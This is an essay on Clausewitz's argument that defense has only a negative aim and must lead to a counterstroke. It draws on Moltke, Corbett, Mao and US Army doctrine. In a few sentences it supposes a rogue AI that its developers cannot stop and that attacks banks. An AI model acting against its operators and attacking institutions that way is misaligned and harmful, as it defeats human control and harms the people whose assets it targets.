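# The negative aim of defense and the need for a counterstroke

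## Defense, attack and the negative aim in Clausewitz

Carl von Clausewitz (1780–1831) was a Prussian general whose book *On War* remains a standard work of military theory. In its sixth part, on defense, he wrote that defense is the stronger form of war but has only a negative aim, which is to preserve what one has and defeat the attacker's intention. Attack has the positive aim of gaining something or changing the situation, for example by taking territory or destroying the enemy's forces. He concluded that a defender should go over to the attack as soon as he is strong enough. His argument was about armies, but it also bears on whether people defending themselves against a rogue AI, a system that its own developers and operators cannot readily stop, could settle for repelling its attacks.

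### An unfinished book

Clausewitz joined the Prussian army at twelve and fought his first campaigns on the Rhine, against revolutionary France, in 1793 and 1794. The French captured him in 1806, when the Prussian army collapsed at Jena. He came home and helped reform the army, but left it in 1812 to join the Russians because he opposed Prussia's forced alliance with Napoleon. That year he served on the defending side, which first retreated and then pursued the French. He was back in Prussian service by the Waterloo campaign of 1815.

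Clausewitz began writing short essays on his views on strategy at Coblenz in 1816. Two years later he became director of the war academy in Berlin, where he had no say over the teaching but plenty of time to write. He stopped writing in 1830, when the army moved him to the artillery. He sealed his papers in packets, hoping to return to them the following winter, but died of cholera in November 1831 without reopening them. His widow, Marie von Clausewitz, began to publish them in 1832.

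The text of *On War* that Clausewitz's widow published was a draft, and he had left notes warning readers of this. In July 1827 he described the first six of its eight books as still a formless mass. He meant to rework them around a distinction between wars that aim to overthrow the enemy and wars that aim only to take some land on his frontier. In a second note, undated but apparently later, he was harsher about Book VI, on defense, calling it a mere attempt that he would have completely reworked. He was satisfied only with the first chapter of Book I.

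The same undated note lists propositions that Clausewitz considered evident. The first is that defense, with its negative aim, is the stronger form and attack, with its positive aim, the weaker. So the central claim was his settled opinion, however he would have revised the chapters around it. He might well have changed its scope, though. The opening chapter of Book VI compares defense and attack in general, without asking whether the attacker wants to destroy the defender or merely to take a province from him. That could make a great difference to a defender who is deciding how far to go.

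### What makes an act defensive

Clausewitz defined defense in *On War* as parrying a blow. To parry is to repel an attack without counterattacking. His only test for defense was awaiting the blow, which means leaving the first move to the attacker. An engagement is defensive if the troops wait for the enemy's charge, a battle is defensive if the army waits for the enemy to appear in front of its lines and within range, and a campaign is defensive if the army waits for the enemy to enter its theater of operations.

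The test is who moves first, regardless of which side is in the right, is larger or does more killing. Clausewitz thought that a purely passive defense would contradict the idea of war, since only one side would be waging it. A defender therefore has to return the enemy's blows, and Clausewitz described defense as a shield made up of well-directed blows. At any level of war, these blows count as part of the defense as long as the defender delivers them within his own position or theater.

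An act can therefore be violent, even aggressive in manner, and still be defensive. What limits a defense is its aim.

### The two aims in English

English translations word these terms differently. Colonel J. J. Graham translated *On War* in 1873, and Michael Howard and Peter Paret published a new translation in 1976. The comparison below uses their wording from the first chapter of Book VI.

| Idea | Graham (1873) | Howard and Paret (1976) |
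|---|---|---|
| What defense is | "warding off a blow" | "parrying of a blow" |
| How one recognizes it | "the state of expectancy" | "awaiting the blow" |
| The aim of defense | "a negative object, that of preserving" | "a passive purpose: preservation" |
| The same aim, a few lines later | "a negative object" | "a negative object" |
| The aim of attack | "a positive object that of conquering" | "a positive one: conquest" |

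Graham used one term for the aim of defense. Howard and Paret used two, of which "passive purpose" is the less apt. The aim is negative because the defender wants to stop something from happening, and he may have to fight very hard to stop it. In the same chapter, Howard and Paret also used "passivity" for a way of fighting in which a commander never hits back, and Clausewitz called a battle fought wholly on that principle absurd. The similar wording may mislead readers into thinking that a defender with a passive purpose must behave passively.

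In *Clausewitz’s Categories of War and the Supersession of ‘Absolute War’*, Christopher Bassford (2023) finds very serious infelicities in the English translations, especially Howard and Paret's. He attributes much of the remaining confusion about the book to material retained in the posthumous text. The damage to the argument about defense is small, because the two versions name the aim differently but give the same premises in the same order and reach the same conclusion.

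### From "easier" to "stronger"

The reasoning in the first chapter of Book VI is short enough to set out in full:

1. The object of defense is to preserve, and the object of attack is to gain. If both sides have equal means, preserving is easier than gaining, so defense is easier than attack.
2. Conquest increases a belligerent's capacity to wage war, and preservation does not. Defense is thus the easier course with the smaller reward, and Clausewitz expressed this by calling it the stronger form of war with a negative aim.
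3. A belligerent should therefore use defense only so long as weakness compels him to, and should give it up once he is strong enough to pursue a positive aim.

Clausewitz argued that defense is easier than attack because the defender already holds what the attacker wants, so any time the attacker wastes helps the defender, and because the defender has the benefit of position. In *Excerpts from On War*, he adds the advantages of surprise, attacks from several sides at once, the resources of the home theater, popular support and moral forces.

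Defense is "stronger" in the narrow sense that a given force can accomplish more by holding than by taking. A large enough attacker can still overcome this advantage, so the claim does not mean that defenders usually win. The first step of the argument also has a weakness. If preserving is easier only because it is a smaller task, then calling defense the stronger form means little more than that small tasks are easier than large ones. The claim has substance only if waiting and position help the defender in the fighting itself, even when both sides care equally about the hill or town in question. Clausewitz thought they do, and he compared the two forms on that basis in the next two chapters of *On War*, first in tactics and then in strategy.

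Clausewitz did not believe that every method of defense had been superior in its time. He wrote that in the Thirty Years War, deployment was such a large part of a battle that the side already in position had the advantage. Troops then learned to maneuver, and the attack gained the advantage. Defenders regained it by moving behind rivers and into mountains, until attackers became mobile enough to follow them there and go around their positions. Defenders stretched their lines in response, and attackers concentrated at a few points and broke through. By his count, the attack had gained the upper hand three times. Each time the defense changed its methods, most recently by keeping troops massed, concealed and ready to move. Writing about land warfare, he predicted that the defense would find an answer to any future invention too, because a defender can always count on the ground.

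Clausewitz also argues by contradiction that defense is the stronger form. Attack already has the more valuable aim, so if it were also the stronger form, nobody would have a reason to defend. Yet commanders do defend, so attack cannot have both advantages. To use invented numbers, suppose a commander values a conquest at 10 and the preservation of what he has at 4. If we leave aside the cost of failure, he will choose to defend only when his chance of success in defense is more than two and a half times his chance in attack. His choice to defend therefore suggests that he thinks the odds are much better in defense.

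This proof is incomplete. Many defenders did not choose to defend but had to because the enemy moved first. Others may not want conquest under any circumstances. We cannot infer from either group's defending which form is stronger.

Clausewitz's appeal to experience is a stronger argument because it concerns commanders who had a choice. He observed that a belligerent with armies in two theaters almost always attacks with the stronger army and defends with the weaker. Graham's translation makes it clear that both armies belong to the same side, whereas Howard and Paret's sentence could also describe two opponents. The natural explanation is that commanders trust a weaker force to hold where they would not trust it to advance. However, Clausewitz named no campaigns as examples, and he concluded only that commanders accept defense as the stronger form even when they would personally rather attack.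 They could be mistaken, though it would be odd if so many had made the same mistake with so much at stake.

The final step, from "stronger form, negative aim" to the rule that one should abandon defense when one can, needs the further premise that a belligerent able to pursue a positive aim has some reason to want one. A king who hopes to enlarge his territory obviously has such a reason, but a state content with its borders may not. That state could accept everything Clausewitz wrote about the relative strength of the two forms and still remain on the defensive. He thought that it too must eventually deliver a counterstroke, in which the defender goes on the offensive against the enemy's power to attack again, but the comparison of the two forms does not by itself establish this.

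The rule is also conditional on relative strength. Under it, a weak defender continues to defend, with no set date for changing to the attack. Clausewitz expected relative strength to shift, since a successful defense usually leaves the defender better placed than before.

### Why the question carries over to a rogue AI

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts against the will of its developers and operators and that they cannot readily stop. This definition excludes a faulty program that its operator can switch off and a hacking tool that does what its operator wants.

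A defense against such a system could succeed completely and still leave the attacker running. Suppose that a bank blocks every attempt a rogue AI makes on its accounts. The bank has achieved its negative aim of keeping its money, but the AI can try again tomorrow, or try another bank. Removing the AI is a positive aim, which defense alone cannot achieve. Chiabotti (2018), in *Clausewitz as Counterpuncher*, draws the same distinction for states, arguing that because defense serves a negative object, nations must eventually take the offensive to achieve their goals, especially if they want to eliminate a threat. He adds that Sparta went to war with Athens on this reasoning, as Germany did with the Soviet Union in 1941, and that both wars were disastrous for the side that began them. Wanting to eliminate a threat therefore does not show that attacking it is wise. We also can't assume that defense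 would be the stronger form against a rogue AI, because Clausewitz based its lasting superiority on terrain, and it is far from clear what the equivalent would be in a computer network. His argument about aims carries over most easily, because it depends only on the difference between stopping an attack and stopping the attacker.

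## Strategic defense and tactical offense

An army can be on the defensive in a campaign and still attack in every battle it fights, because Clausewitz's test for defense, awaiting the blow, applies separately at each level of war. The tactical level is that of the battle. Above it is strategy, by which Clausewitz meant the use of battles in a campaign or in the war as a whole. The U.S. Army's *FM 3-0 Operations* (2022) still divides war into levels, and it states that battles become disconnected and unfocused without the context the higher levels provide.

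Frederick the Great of Prussia invaded the Austrian province of Silesia in December 1740. An Austrian army came to retake it the next spring, and Frederick attacked that army at Mollwitz. He was the attacker in the war, the defender in the campaign and the attacker in the battle. Clausewitz listed Mollwitz among his examples of defense. His rival Antoine-Henri Jomini, a Swiss staff officer, used Frederick's conquest of Silesia to illustrate offensive war, as Julian Corbett notes in *Some Principles of Maritime Strategy* (1911). Both can be right, because Clausewitz was describing the campaign and Jomini the war.

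### Blows that remain defensive

The blows that make up Clausewitz's shield can be of any size. In a defensive battle, the commander can send some divisions forward while the rest hold, and even soldiers who stand still and await a charge fire at the attackers.

In the eighth chapter of Book VI, Clausewitz argued that waiting for the expected attack makes a defender's conduct defensive. Once the attack comes, the defender can respond in any way, including by attacking, and still be on the defensive. Clausewitz thought that waiting and fighting alternate during a campaign, so a defender who has just driven off one assault goes back to waiting for the next.

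The rule does not specify how far the response may go. Clausewitz thought it a mistake to stop at the frontier, as if a defense were meant only to expel the enemy and going on to a strategic attack were no part of it. His vocabulary is hard to use because "counterstroke," in Graham's translation, can mean any action the defender takes after waiting, from a garrison's sortie to an invasion. It is clearer to reserve the word for the move to the strategic offensive and to call the smaller blows tactical counterattacks.

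### Four ways to resist an invasion

Clausewitz worked out the rule for a commander whose army must defend a theater of war. He described four methods, which differ in how long the commander waits before he fights.

A defending commander can attack as soon as the enemy enters the theater, as Frederick did at Mollwitz and at Hohenfriedberg in 1745. This spares the country most of the damage of an invasion. But the battle is certain, and the defender has to beat a fresh opponent. At Hohenfriedberg the Austrians were just coming down from the Silesian mountains, and Clausewitz pointed out that neither fatigue nor leaving detachments behind had noticeably weakened them.

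Alternatively, the defender can take up a position close to the frontier, wait until the enemy appears and intends to attack, and then attack first. Clausewitz's examples are Czaslau (1742), Soor (1745) and Rossbach (1757). The defender may gain no time by this, but he gains a chance that the enemy will fail to make up his mind, so a battle that would have been certain becomes only likely. The disadvantage is that he lets the enemy come closer and gives him more choice of when to fight.

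A more patient commander waits in his position until the enemy assaults it. Frederick did so in his fortified camp at Bunzelwitz in 1761, and the Austrians and Russians never attacked. Clausewitz remarked that many generals have advanced on such a position and given up at the last moment or after one attempt. If the enemy does attack, the defender fights on ground he has prepared and can still counterattack with part of his force. The drawback is that the enemy may stay for a long time on the land he has already entered.

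Finally, the commander can retreat into the interior of the country. The invader must then besiege or blockade the fortresses he passes, garrison what he has taken and march farther from home, so he arrives weaker than he set out. If he is irresolute, he may also lose the will to fight, telling himself that he already holds so much of the country that a battle is no longer necessary. Clausewitz had in mind the retreats of 1812 in Russia and of 1810 to Torres Vedras in Portugal. This method harms the defender more than any other, because the enemy occupies and lives off a large part of his country.

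Clausewitz concluded that the longer the defender waits, the stronger the defense grows and the more he sacrifices. Lost provinces weaken an army only later and indirectly, through missing recruits and supplies, so the defender gains strength now at the expense of the future. Clausewitz compared him to a man too poor for his circumstances, who has to borrow. On this reasoning, a commander should wait only until he is strong enough. In practice he often has little choice, because a deep retreat needs a large country and its prospects also depend on where the fortresses stand and how the inhabitants behave.

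If the defender stands near the frontier and the enemy declines battle, the defender has achieved his negative aim, because the enemy has not obtained the theater he came for. After a deep retreat, the enemy may already hold it. Clausewitz described the territory as merely lent to the enemy, but the defender still has to act at some point to get it back. A standstill therefore harms the defender most after a deep retreat, even though retreating this way most improves his odds in a battle.

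We should be careful about drawing conclusions from these examples, because most come from one king's wars and Clausewitz chose them to illustrate the methods, without counting how often each method failed. He himself doubted that strong positions were the real reason attackers had halted and gone home in many campaigns. Often, he thought, the attacking government had never much wanted the war, and its general blamed mountains, rivers or his allies to hide this.

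Clausewitz made the same point, that a position deters only an attacker who expects to lose the battle for it, by comparing two opponents. The Austrian marshal Leopold von Daun was cautious, and a good position or a clever maneuver could hold him in check. Napoleon ignored such schemes and sought battle because he was confident of winning. Clausewitz therefore thought it would be folly to try against Napoleon what the Prussians had dared to try against Daun.

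### Combining the two levels

If we take the campaign as the strategic level and the battle as the tactical one, offense and defense can be combined in four ways. The two examples of strategic defense below are from Clausewitz, and the other two are from Corbett, a British naval historian.

| | Tactical defense | Tactical offense |
|---|---|---|
| **Strategic defense** | Bunzelwitz, 1761: Frederick waits in a fortified camp for an assault | Hohenfriedberg, 1745: Frederick attacks the Austrians as they enter Silesia |
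| **Strategic offense** | Elliot Islands, 1904: the Japanese fleet prepares a defensive position to cover the landing of an army | Vienna, 1805: Napoleon marches on the Austrian capital and destroys the army protecting it |

The Japanese fleet took up a defensive position in a protected anchorage so that Japan's Second Army could land safely on the Liaotung Peninsula and advance against the Russians. The position served an invasion, although someone looking only at the fleet might think it had given up the initiative.

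Soldiers associate this pairing of strategic offense and tactical defense with Helmuth von Moltke the Elder, who directed the Prussian General Staff in the wars of 1864 to 1871. His April 1861 *Memorandum on the Effect of Improvements in Firearms on Battlefield Tactics* examined how the new rifled weapons would affect an attack. Prussian cannon could hit a body of troops at up to 2,500 paces with at least half their shots, and the infantry rifle was accurate to about 600 paces and very quick to reload. Soldiers could use these weapons fully only while standing still. When they advanced, they blocked their own artillery's line of fire and gave up most of their own fire, while two columns of a defending battalion could fire as many as 1,000 bullets at approaching infantry before it reached them.

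The defender therefore had a decisive advantage in the first stage of a battle. An army that wanted to gain something could still use this advantage by maneuvering so that the enemy had to attack it on ground that the army had chosen. It would switch to the tactical offensive once losses, shock and fatigue had worn the enemy down. Moltke wanted the enemy to attack, so he even advised against the obstacles that commanders had traditionally wanted in front of their lines. He preferred an open field of 3,000 to 5,000 paces in front and cover for his reserves behind.

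The difficulty is getting the enemy to attack. Moltke wrote only that the enemy must have strategic reasons to do so, but one of his own plans, described by Corbett, suggests a way to create them. His first war plan against France, in 1859, was to occupy Alsace-Lorraine and hold it, without striking at Paris or the main French army, until Prussia was strong enough to do more or could obtain a favorable peace. France would have had to attack him there or leave him in possession of the two provinces.

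Moltke did not claim that this would always work. An enemy may decline to attack or may march around the position, and then the defender can stop him only by attacking. The advantage also disappears where there is no open ground in front of the defender. If the enemy himself held a position with open ground in front, Moltke meant to avoid it and maneuver so that the battle took place elsewhere. His argument was also a forecast, since he admitted that nobody yet had experience of the perfected weapons in war. He counted on Prussia's neighbors not having equally good firearms in the near future.

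Prussia did not always have the strength for a strategic offensive. Howard, in *War Plans*, describes a plan for war with France under which Prussia would have needed nearly seven weeks to bring up an adequate force. Until then its army would have stood on the defensive behind the Rhine and the Main, on the flank of a French advance. Howard adds that such a defense could have been decisive only if an offensive followed.

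### Later writers on attack within defense

Corbett disliked calling whole wars offensive or defensive, because it suggests that a belligerent has to choose between the two. A country that attacks on its main front has to defend nearly everywhere else, and even a garrison behind walls sometimes has to strike at its besiegers. He would have preferred to call wars positive or negative by their aim, but found that this did not sort them neatly either. Japan went to war in 1904 mainly to prevent Russia from absorbing Korea, a negative aim, but the only effective way to achieve it was to take Korea. Later in the war, the Russian Baltic fleet had to break through the Japanese fleet, which stood on the defensive in its home waters and won what Corbett called the most decisive naval victory on record.

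Corbett also thought that Frederick's best-known operations and the English attacks on the Spanish Armada were counterattacks made from a generally defensive posture. In his view, admirers mistook them for a true offensive and wrongly concluded that attack is the best defense. For Corbett, the essence of defense was to wait deliberately for a chance to strike. A successful blow might then cripple the enemy enough for the defender to go over to the offensive. He thus treated the blow and the offensive as separate steps, and a defender who strikes may never be able to go over to the offensive.

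Mao Zedong distinguished more sharply between passive and active defense in *Problems of Strategy in China's Revolutionary War*, a 1936 essay in the *Selected Works of Mao Tse-tung*. The communist Red Army had spent years fighting off campaigns of "encirclement and suppression" by the much larger forces of the Kuomintang, the party that governed China. In passive defense, which Mao called spurious, an army tries to hold everywhere and never strikes, while in active defense it defends in order to counterattack and take the offensive.

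Active defense as Mao described it begins with a retreat, so it resembles the deep retreat in Clausewitz's list. The weaker army withdraws into its own base area until conditions there favor it. Mao named six such conditions:

- active support from the population
- favorable ground
- a concentrated army
- knowledge of the enemy's weak spots
- a tired and demoralized enemy
- mistakes by the enemy

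Mao wanted at least two of these conditions met before going over to the counter-offensive, which he considered the final stage of a defensive campaign. A counter-offensive uses the methods of an offensive, but Mao wrote that it is "not exactly an offensive", because the enemy is still attacking when it begins.

The Red Army's first campaign of this kind in Jiangxi (Kiangsi) province shows how it worked. By Mao's figures, about 100,000 Kuomintang troops advanced in eight columns against about 40,000 communists. The two main Kuomintang divisions had some 14,000 men each, so the Red Army could heavily outnumber either one by fighting them separately. It waited near the center of its territory, attacked one division and captured 9,000 men and the divisional commander. Then it chased the other division and destroyed half of it. The two battles took five days, from December 27, 1930, to January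 1, 1931. Although the Red Army was outnumbered and on the defensive in the campaign as a whole, it had arranged to attack with superior numbers in each battle.

Mao had a personal stake in the argument, because he blamed his rivals within the party for the defeat of 1934. In his view, their passive defense had cost the Red Army its Jiangxi base and forced it onto the Long March. They had answered that luring the enemy in could no longer work, because the Kuomintang now advanced behind lines of blockhouses and would keep whatever ground the Red Army gave up. The Red Army did not try the retreat Mao recommended, so we can't tell from that campaign which side was right. The earlier victories show that luring the enemy in could work against columns that marched into communist territory without support from one another.

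American doctrine is less polemical but agrees with Mao on the main point. The Dupuy Institute, which studies military history, quotes the 2017 edition of the Army's operations manual: "Normally, the defense alone cannot achieve a decisive victory." The manual adds that a defense can set the conditions for a counterattack or counteroffensive that regains the initiative. *Basics of Defensive Operations*, a chapter in an older Army tactics manual, opens with Clausewitz's sentence about the shield and continues in much the same way. The Army replaced the 2017 manual in 2022 with an edition whose section on defense ends with the transition to offense. *Army FM 3-0 (March 2025)* (Maxwell 2025) introduces the edition that followed in March 2025.

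American analysts attribute a similar view to today's Chinese army. According to *PLAA Defensive Operations*, the army regards defense as inherently stronger because the defender benefits from terrain and time, although modern information technology has reduced both advantages. It also holds that defensive actions alone cannot destroy an opponent.

These armies are describing decisive victory, which a defender does not always need. A government that only wants an invader to leave could be content with a result that its generals consider indecisive. The word "normally" in the American manual also allows for exceptions. The doctrine is good evidence that professional soldiers expect to attack at some stage of a defense, but weaker evidence that a state must carry the attack into the enemy's country.

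### Telling a counterattack from a counterstroke

A tactical counterattack differs from a counterstroke in its effect on the enemy's ability to attack again. Aggressiveness does not distinguish them, because all of these writers want the defender to hit back. A tactical counterattack only restores the defended area, leaving the enemy with the means to return. A counterstroke damages the enemy's ability to do so, for example by destroying his army or taking the base he needs for another attempt.

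The Jiangxi victories were tactical counterattacks by this test, even though one of them captured a division headquarters. Each broke an offensive but left the Kuomintang able to launch another. The Red Army finished defeating the second campaign on May 29, 1931, and the third began on July 1. Mao expected the cycle to end only when the balance of forces had changed fundamentally.

Daun's victory over Frederick at Kolin in June 1757 was similarly limited. It forced Frederick to abandon his invasion of Bohemia, but Daun did not press him when he left the battlefield with only 18,000 men. Clausewitz thought an energetic pursuit might have made Kolin one of the most brilliant victories in military history. Frederick won at Rossbach less than five months later.

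Napoleon's campaign of 1805 was strategically offensive. Austria had sent its main army to take northern Italy from him. He could have marched to Italy and driven that army back, which would have restored what he held there. Instead he struck at Vienna, destroyed the Austrian army at home and occupied the capital before the troops in Italy could return to stop him.

A raid on the attacker's supply base is harder to classify. Corbett observed that a besieged fortress will fall sooner or later unless its garrison can cripple the besieger's power of attack by striking at his siege works or communications. Suppose the garrison sends out a force that burns a depot thirty miles behind the enemy's lines. If the depot held only food, and the enemy can replace it within a month, he will break off the siege but return before winter. The raid will have repelled only one attack, although it looks like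 a counterstroke because it landed well outside the defended area.

Now suppose that the same depot held the enemy's only heavy siege guns and that he needs two years to cast new ones. The raiders travel the same thirty miles and run the same risks, but this time they leave him unable to besiege the fortress again for two years. The raid counts as a counterstroke for that long, even though the raiders then go home. In either case, the commander of the garrison can learn very little from the distance about which kind of blow he is about to strike. He has to find out what is in the depot and how quickly the enemy can replace it.

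## Why Clausewitz held that a defender must strike back

Clausewitz's reasons why a defender must go over to the offensive are spread over several chapters of Books VI and VIII, sometimes with more than one in a paragraph. He never combined them into one complete proof, but they amount to four arguments, which concern the purpose of a war, the meaning of the word "war", how soon a beaten enemy recovers, and the odds of withstanding repeated attacks. A defender who can dismiss one of these arguments may still have to accept another.

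Clausewitz based this conclusion on experience as well as logic. Kiesling, reviewing Sumida's *Decoding Clausewitz*, writes that he learned from Napoleon's defeat of Prussia and Russia's defeat of Napoleon. He concluded from these and the other wars of 1792 to 1815 that defense is superior, especially when a counterattack follows it.

### The argument from purpose

In the first chapter of Book VI, Clausewitz argued that a war naturally begins with defense and ends with attack. He reasoned that a belligerent should stay on the defensive only while he is too weak to pursue a positive aim, and that a defensive victory usually leaves him relatively stronger. Clausewitz thought a war in which the defender used his victories only to ward off blows would be as "absurd" as a battle in which the troops stayed passive in everything they did. The German word, which appears in the selection *Grundgedanken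 über Krieg und Kriegführung*, is *widersinnig*, literally "contrary to sense", so he was accusing such a defender of contradicting himself.

Clausewitz's comparison with a passive battle does not support the claim that a defender must strike back. Troops who never fire a shot will lose their position, so their passivity defeats their own aim. A state that beats back an invasion and halts at its own border still has its territory. If it wanted only to keep that territory, it has succeeded, and its decision to halt does not seem contradictory.

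For such a state the argument assumes what it should prove, because the rule applies only to a belligerent with a reason to want a positive aim. Clausewitz assumed that everyone had such a reason, since conquest increases the means of waging war, but in Book VIII he admitted that whether it does depends on where the conquered land lies. A province that adjoins the conqueror's country may strengthen him, but one that sticks out between hostile territories can weaken his army so much that he has to leave without a battle, as the Austrians did whenever they entered Provence from Italy.

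*Righteous Resistance* (2025), an article on Clausewitz's political theory of defense, makes a related criticism of his claim that defense is the stronger form of war. It finds that his detailed arguments mostly support the narrower claim that the merits of defense depend on the defender's political circumstances. The merits of going over to the attack seem to depend on those circumstances too.

Clausewitz expected readers to object that many defenders had stayed on the defensive to the end. He replied that he was discussing general ideas, and that in all these cases the moment for a counterstroke had not yet arrived. He explained even Frederick the Great's last campaigns of the Seven Years' War this way. But this reply would fit any war, because a defender who strikes back confirms the rule, and one who reaches peace without striking can be said to have still been waiting for his moment.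 We could test the rule only if we could tell during a war that a defender was strong enough to strike, had good reason to and still did better by staying where he was, and Clausewitz did not explain how to tell this.

A few chapters later, Clausewitz addressed the defender who wants only to maintain the status quo. He wrote that even for this defender, merely parrying blows contradicts the concept of war, because waging war is more than enduring it. Unlike his earlier argument, this one depends on the nature of war rather than on what the defender wants.

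### The argument from the idea of war

Clausewitz developed this reasoning in Book VI, Chapter 8. Defense requires waiting for the enemy and war requires action, so a defender must do both. The defender's action is always a reaction to what the enemy has done, but Clausewitz did not accept that it naturally ends once the enemy is expelled. He concluded that the idea of retaliation, which Graham translated as "revenge," must underlie every defense.

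In a passage from Book VII that *Grundgedanken über Krieg und Kriegführung* reprints, Clausewitz wrote that we cannot even conceive of defense without an offensive return blow, whereas attack is complete in itself. An attacker also has to defend at times, when his troops rest or when he must protect the ground behind them, but this only slows him down, and Clausewitz called it the attack's original sin.

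We can accept that a defender must fight back without accepting that he must invade. Clausewitz objects to pure defense in *On War* because only one side would be waging the war, but this objection no longer applies once an army meets an invader in battle and drives him out. The Austrians who beat Frederick at Kolin hardly pursued him, yet they had done all the fighting that the concept of war requires. Defense as Clausewitz describes it, a shield made up of blows, already meets the definition of war, which does not specify how far beyond the frontier the defender must carry the fight.

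In the same chapter, Clausewitz partly withdrew his claim that a defender must retaliate. He wrote that whether defeating the attack is enough depends on circumstances. He added that if the attack never comes, the defender is content to keep what he has, and that the defender enjoys the advantages of defense, the stronger form of war, only as long as he limits himself to this modest aim. A defender who goes on to invade therefore gives up some of those advantages.

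Another problem is that the argument relies heavily on definitions Clausewitz found hard to keep apart. An article in Military Strategy Magazine points out that he first defined defense by a stage of waiting and then admitted that an attack could include one too. If attack and defense both include waiting and blows, they differ only in who waits first and for what. That distinction is good enough for classifying a battle, but a government could hardly use it to decide whether to cross a border.

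Clausewitz also argued in this chapter that if the defender's reaction always stopped at expelling the attacker, something would be missing from the balance between attack and defense, however badly the first reaction had hurt the enemy. This reason does not depend on definitions. He did not explain what would be missing, but one plausible reading is that the risks would be unequal, because the defender could lose his country while an attacker who knew that nobody would follow him home could lose only the troops he sent.

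To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that an attacker values a province at 10 and would lose 1 if his invasion failed. The invasion is worth trying, on average, if its chance of success is better than 1 in 11, or about 9%. Now suppose that the defender, with the same army and fortresses, would answer a failed invasion with a counterstroke that adds 10 to the attacker's loss. The attacker would then lose 11 if he failed, so the invasion is worth trying only if its chance of success is better than 11 in 21, or about 52%.

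Chiabotti bases a theory of conventional deterrence on a similar argument. An attacker loses strength as he advances into enemy territory and becomes vulnerable to a counterattack he can no longer answer, which gives him a reason not to invade. This is a serious argument for being able to strike back and letting the enemy know it. But the threat deters only an attacker who expects the counterstroke and cares about the loss, and the defender might achieve the same effect by making the invasion itself more damaging to the attacker. The argument also gives little guidance on whether to carry out the counterstroke once deterrence has failed, unless the enemy or someone else is watching and may attack later.

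### The argument from the wasted victory

Clausewitz's best-known words on this subject are in the fifth chapter of Book VI, where he called "a swift and vigorous assumption of the offensive—the flashing sword of vengeance" the most brilliant point in a defense (Graham's translation). The image appeals to people who like attacking, and out of context it sounds like praise of revenge.

The sentences around the image of the sword are about timing. Just before it, Clausewitz wrote that a defender who has gained an important advantage must return the blow under its protection or expose himself to certain destruction. He compared this to striking iron while it is hot, and said the purpose was to guard against a second attack. He added that how, when and where to do this depended on conditions he had yet to explain. Just after the image, he wrote that anyone who fails to think of going over to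 the offensive at the right moment, or to include it in his idea of defense from the start, will never understand why defense is superior, because he will see only what an attacker destroys and captures.

In this passage, Clausewitz wanted the defender to retaliate in order to stop the enemy from returning, and he did not recommend punishment for its own sake. His word for the sword was *Vergeltungsschwert*, and *Vergeltung* can mean repayment as well as vengeance. Chiabotti asks what good a counterattack would do after a nuclear war that had already destroyed cities and industry. If it could not prevent another attack, this passage would not justify it.

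In Clausewitz's passage about the sword, the offensive follows a successful defense and depends on it, so the passage does not make him an advocate of attacking in general. Sumida, in *The Clausewitz Problem*, lists the belief that he favored offensive action among three common statements about him that are misleading or false.

The argument itself needs three premises:

1. A failed attack leaves the attacker weaker than the defender for a time.
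2. The attacker will recover if the defender leaves him alone.
3. Once he has recovered, he may attack again.

It follows that the defender should use his advantage before it disappears.

Clausewitz had good reasons for the second premise. He thought that defeat lowers the loser's strength and spirits more than victory raises the winner's. Much of a victor's advantage is therefore the enemy's temporary weakness, and it shrinks as the enemy recovers. In *Grundgedanken über Krieg und Kriegführung*, he wrote that a beaten army retreats until something restores the balance, such as reinforcements, the shelter of large fortresses, a major obstacle in the terrain or the overextension of its pursuers. Every pause between successes gives the enemy a chance to recover, resist harder or get help from abroad. Clausewitz therefore considered pursuit a second act of victory, in many cases more important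 than the first. He wrote much of this about belligerents trying to overthrow an enemy, but a beaten army can recover in the same way no matter who began the war.

He also explained why victors so often waste the chance, as Daun did when he failed to press Frederick after Kolin. The winning army comes out of a battle nearly as disordered as the losing one and needs fresh ammunition. Thousands of tired men want the danger to end, and their subordinate commanders pass this wish on to the general, who is tired too. They see pursuit as a luxury when they have already won. Whether the army pursues therefore depends on the general's ambition, energy and even hardness.

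How urgently the defender must strike back depends on which side recovers faster. Suppose that after a failed invasion the attacker has 60,000 men left and the defender has 70,000. If the attacker replaces 5,000 men a month and the defender 2,000, the defender's lead will be gone in a little over three months. With the rates swapped, his lead grows every month and he would do better to wait. Clausewitz held that time usually helps the defender while an attack is pending. Waiting therefore risks wasting the victory only if time starts to favor the attacker after the battle. This is likely when the attacker has a large country to draw on and went home mainly to refit, but not when he has spent his last reserves.

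Clausewitz's account of 1812 illustrates the second possibility. By his figures, 500,000 men crossed the Niemen into Russia, 120,000 fought at Borodino and far fewer reached Moscow. He thought the result so disastrous for the French that the Russians would have been safe from another invasion for a long time even if they had never taken the offensive. That is hard to reconcile with "certain destruction", which overstates the danger of failing to strike. At worst, the defender must face the same enemy again under less favorable conditions.

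The argument also supports something broader than a counterstroke. Clausewitz wrote that a defender who makes no use of a defensive victory and lets it wither has mismanaged the war. A defender could use the victory to pursue the enemy or take the enemy's base. He could also rebuild his own fortresses while the enemy is unable to interfere, bring hesitant allies into the war, or demand a favorable peace. These measures may protect him from a second attack just as well as an invasion would. The argument gives him a reason to act quickly, but it doesn't establish which of these measures he should take.

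### The argument from repeated attack

In Book VIII, on war plans, Clausewitz devoted a chapter to defenders with a limited aim. He began it with the hopeful idea that a defender might only need to hold on until the attacker is exhausted. The attacker wants to gain something, so each time he fails he has spent part of his force for nothing. The defender's losses, however, have achieved their purpose, because he wants only to keep what he has.

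Clausewitz replied that this would be sound if the attacker were certain to give up after a number of failures, and nothing makes it certain. The defender may well wear out first. If armies of 100,000 and 50,000 men lose 10,000 each, the larger has lost a tenth of its strength and the smaller a fifth. The defender has often lost land and supplies too. His argument against pure parrying then runs as follows:

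1. The attacker can repeat his attacks, and nothing guarantees that he will stop.
2. Each attack has some chance of succeeding.
3. Parrying an attack does not take away the attacker's ability to make the next one.

Clausewitz concluded that a defender who only wards off blows has nothing to offset the risk that one of them succeeds "sooner or later".

Clausewitz gave no figures, so the ones that follow are purely an illustration. Let *p* be the chance that a single attack breaks through. The defender holds against one attack with a chance of 1 − *p* and against *n* attacks in a row with a chance of (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one attack breaks through is therefore

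1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p* is 1%, the chance of a breach reaches 50% after 69 attacks, 63% after 100 and 95% after 300. A defense that works 99 times out of 100 will thus probably fail if the enemy attacks often enough. A defender who has survived 68 attacks still faces only a 1% risk in the next one, but the cumulative figures matter when he is deciding in advance whether to keep only defending.

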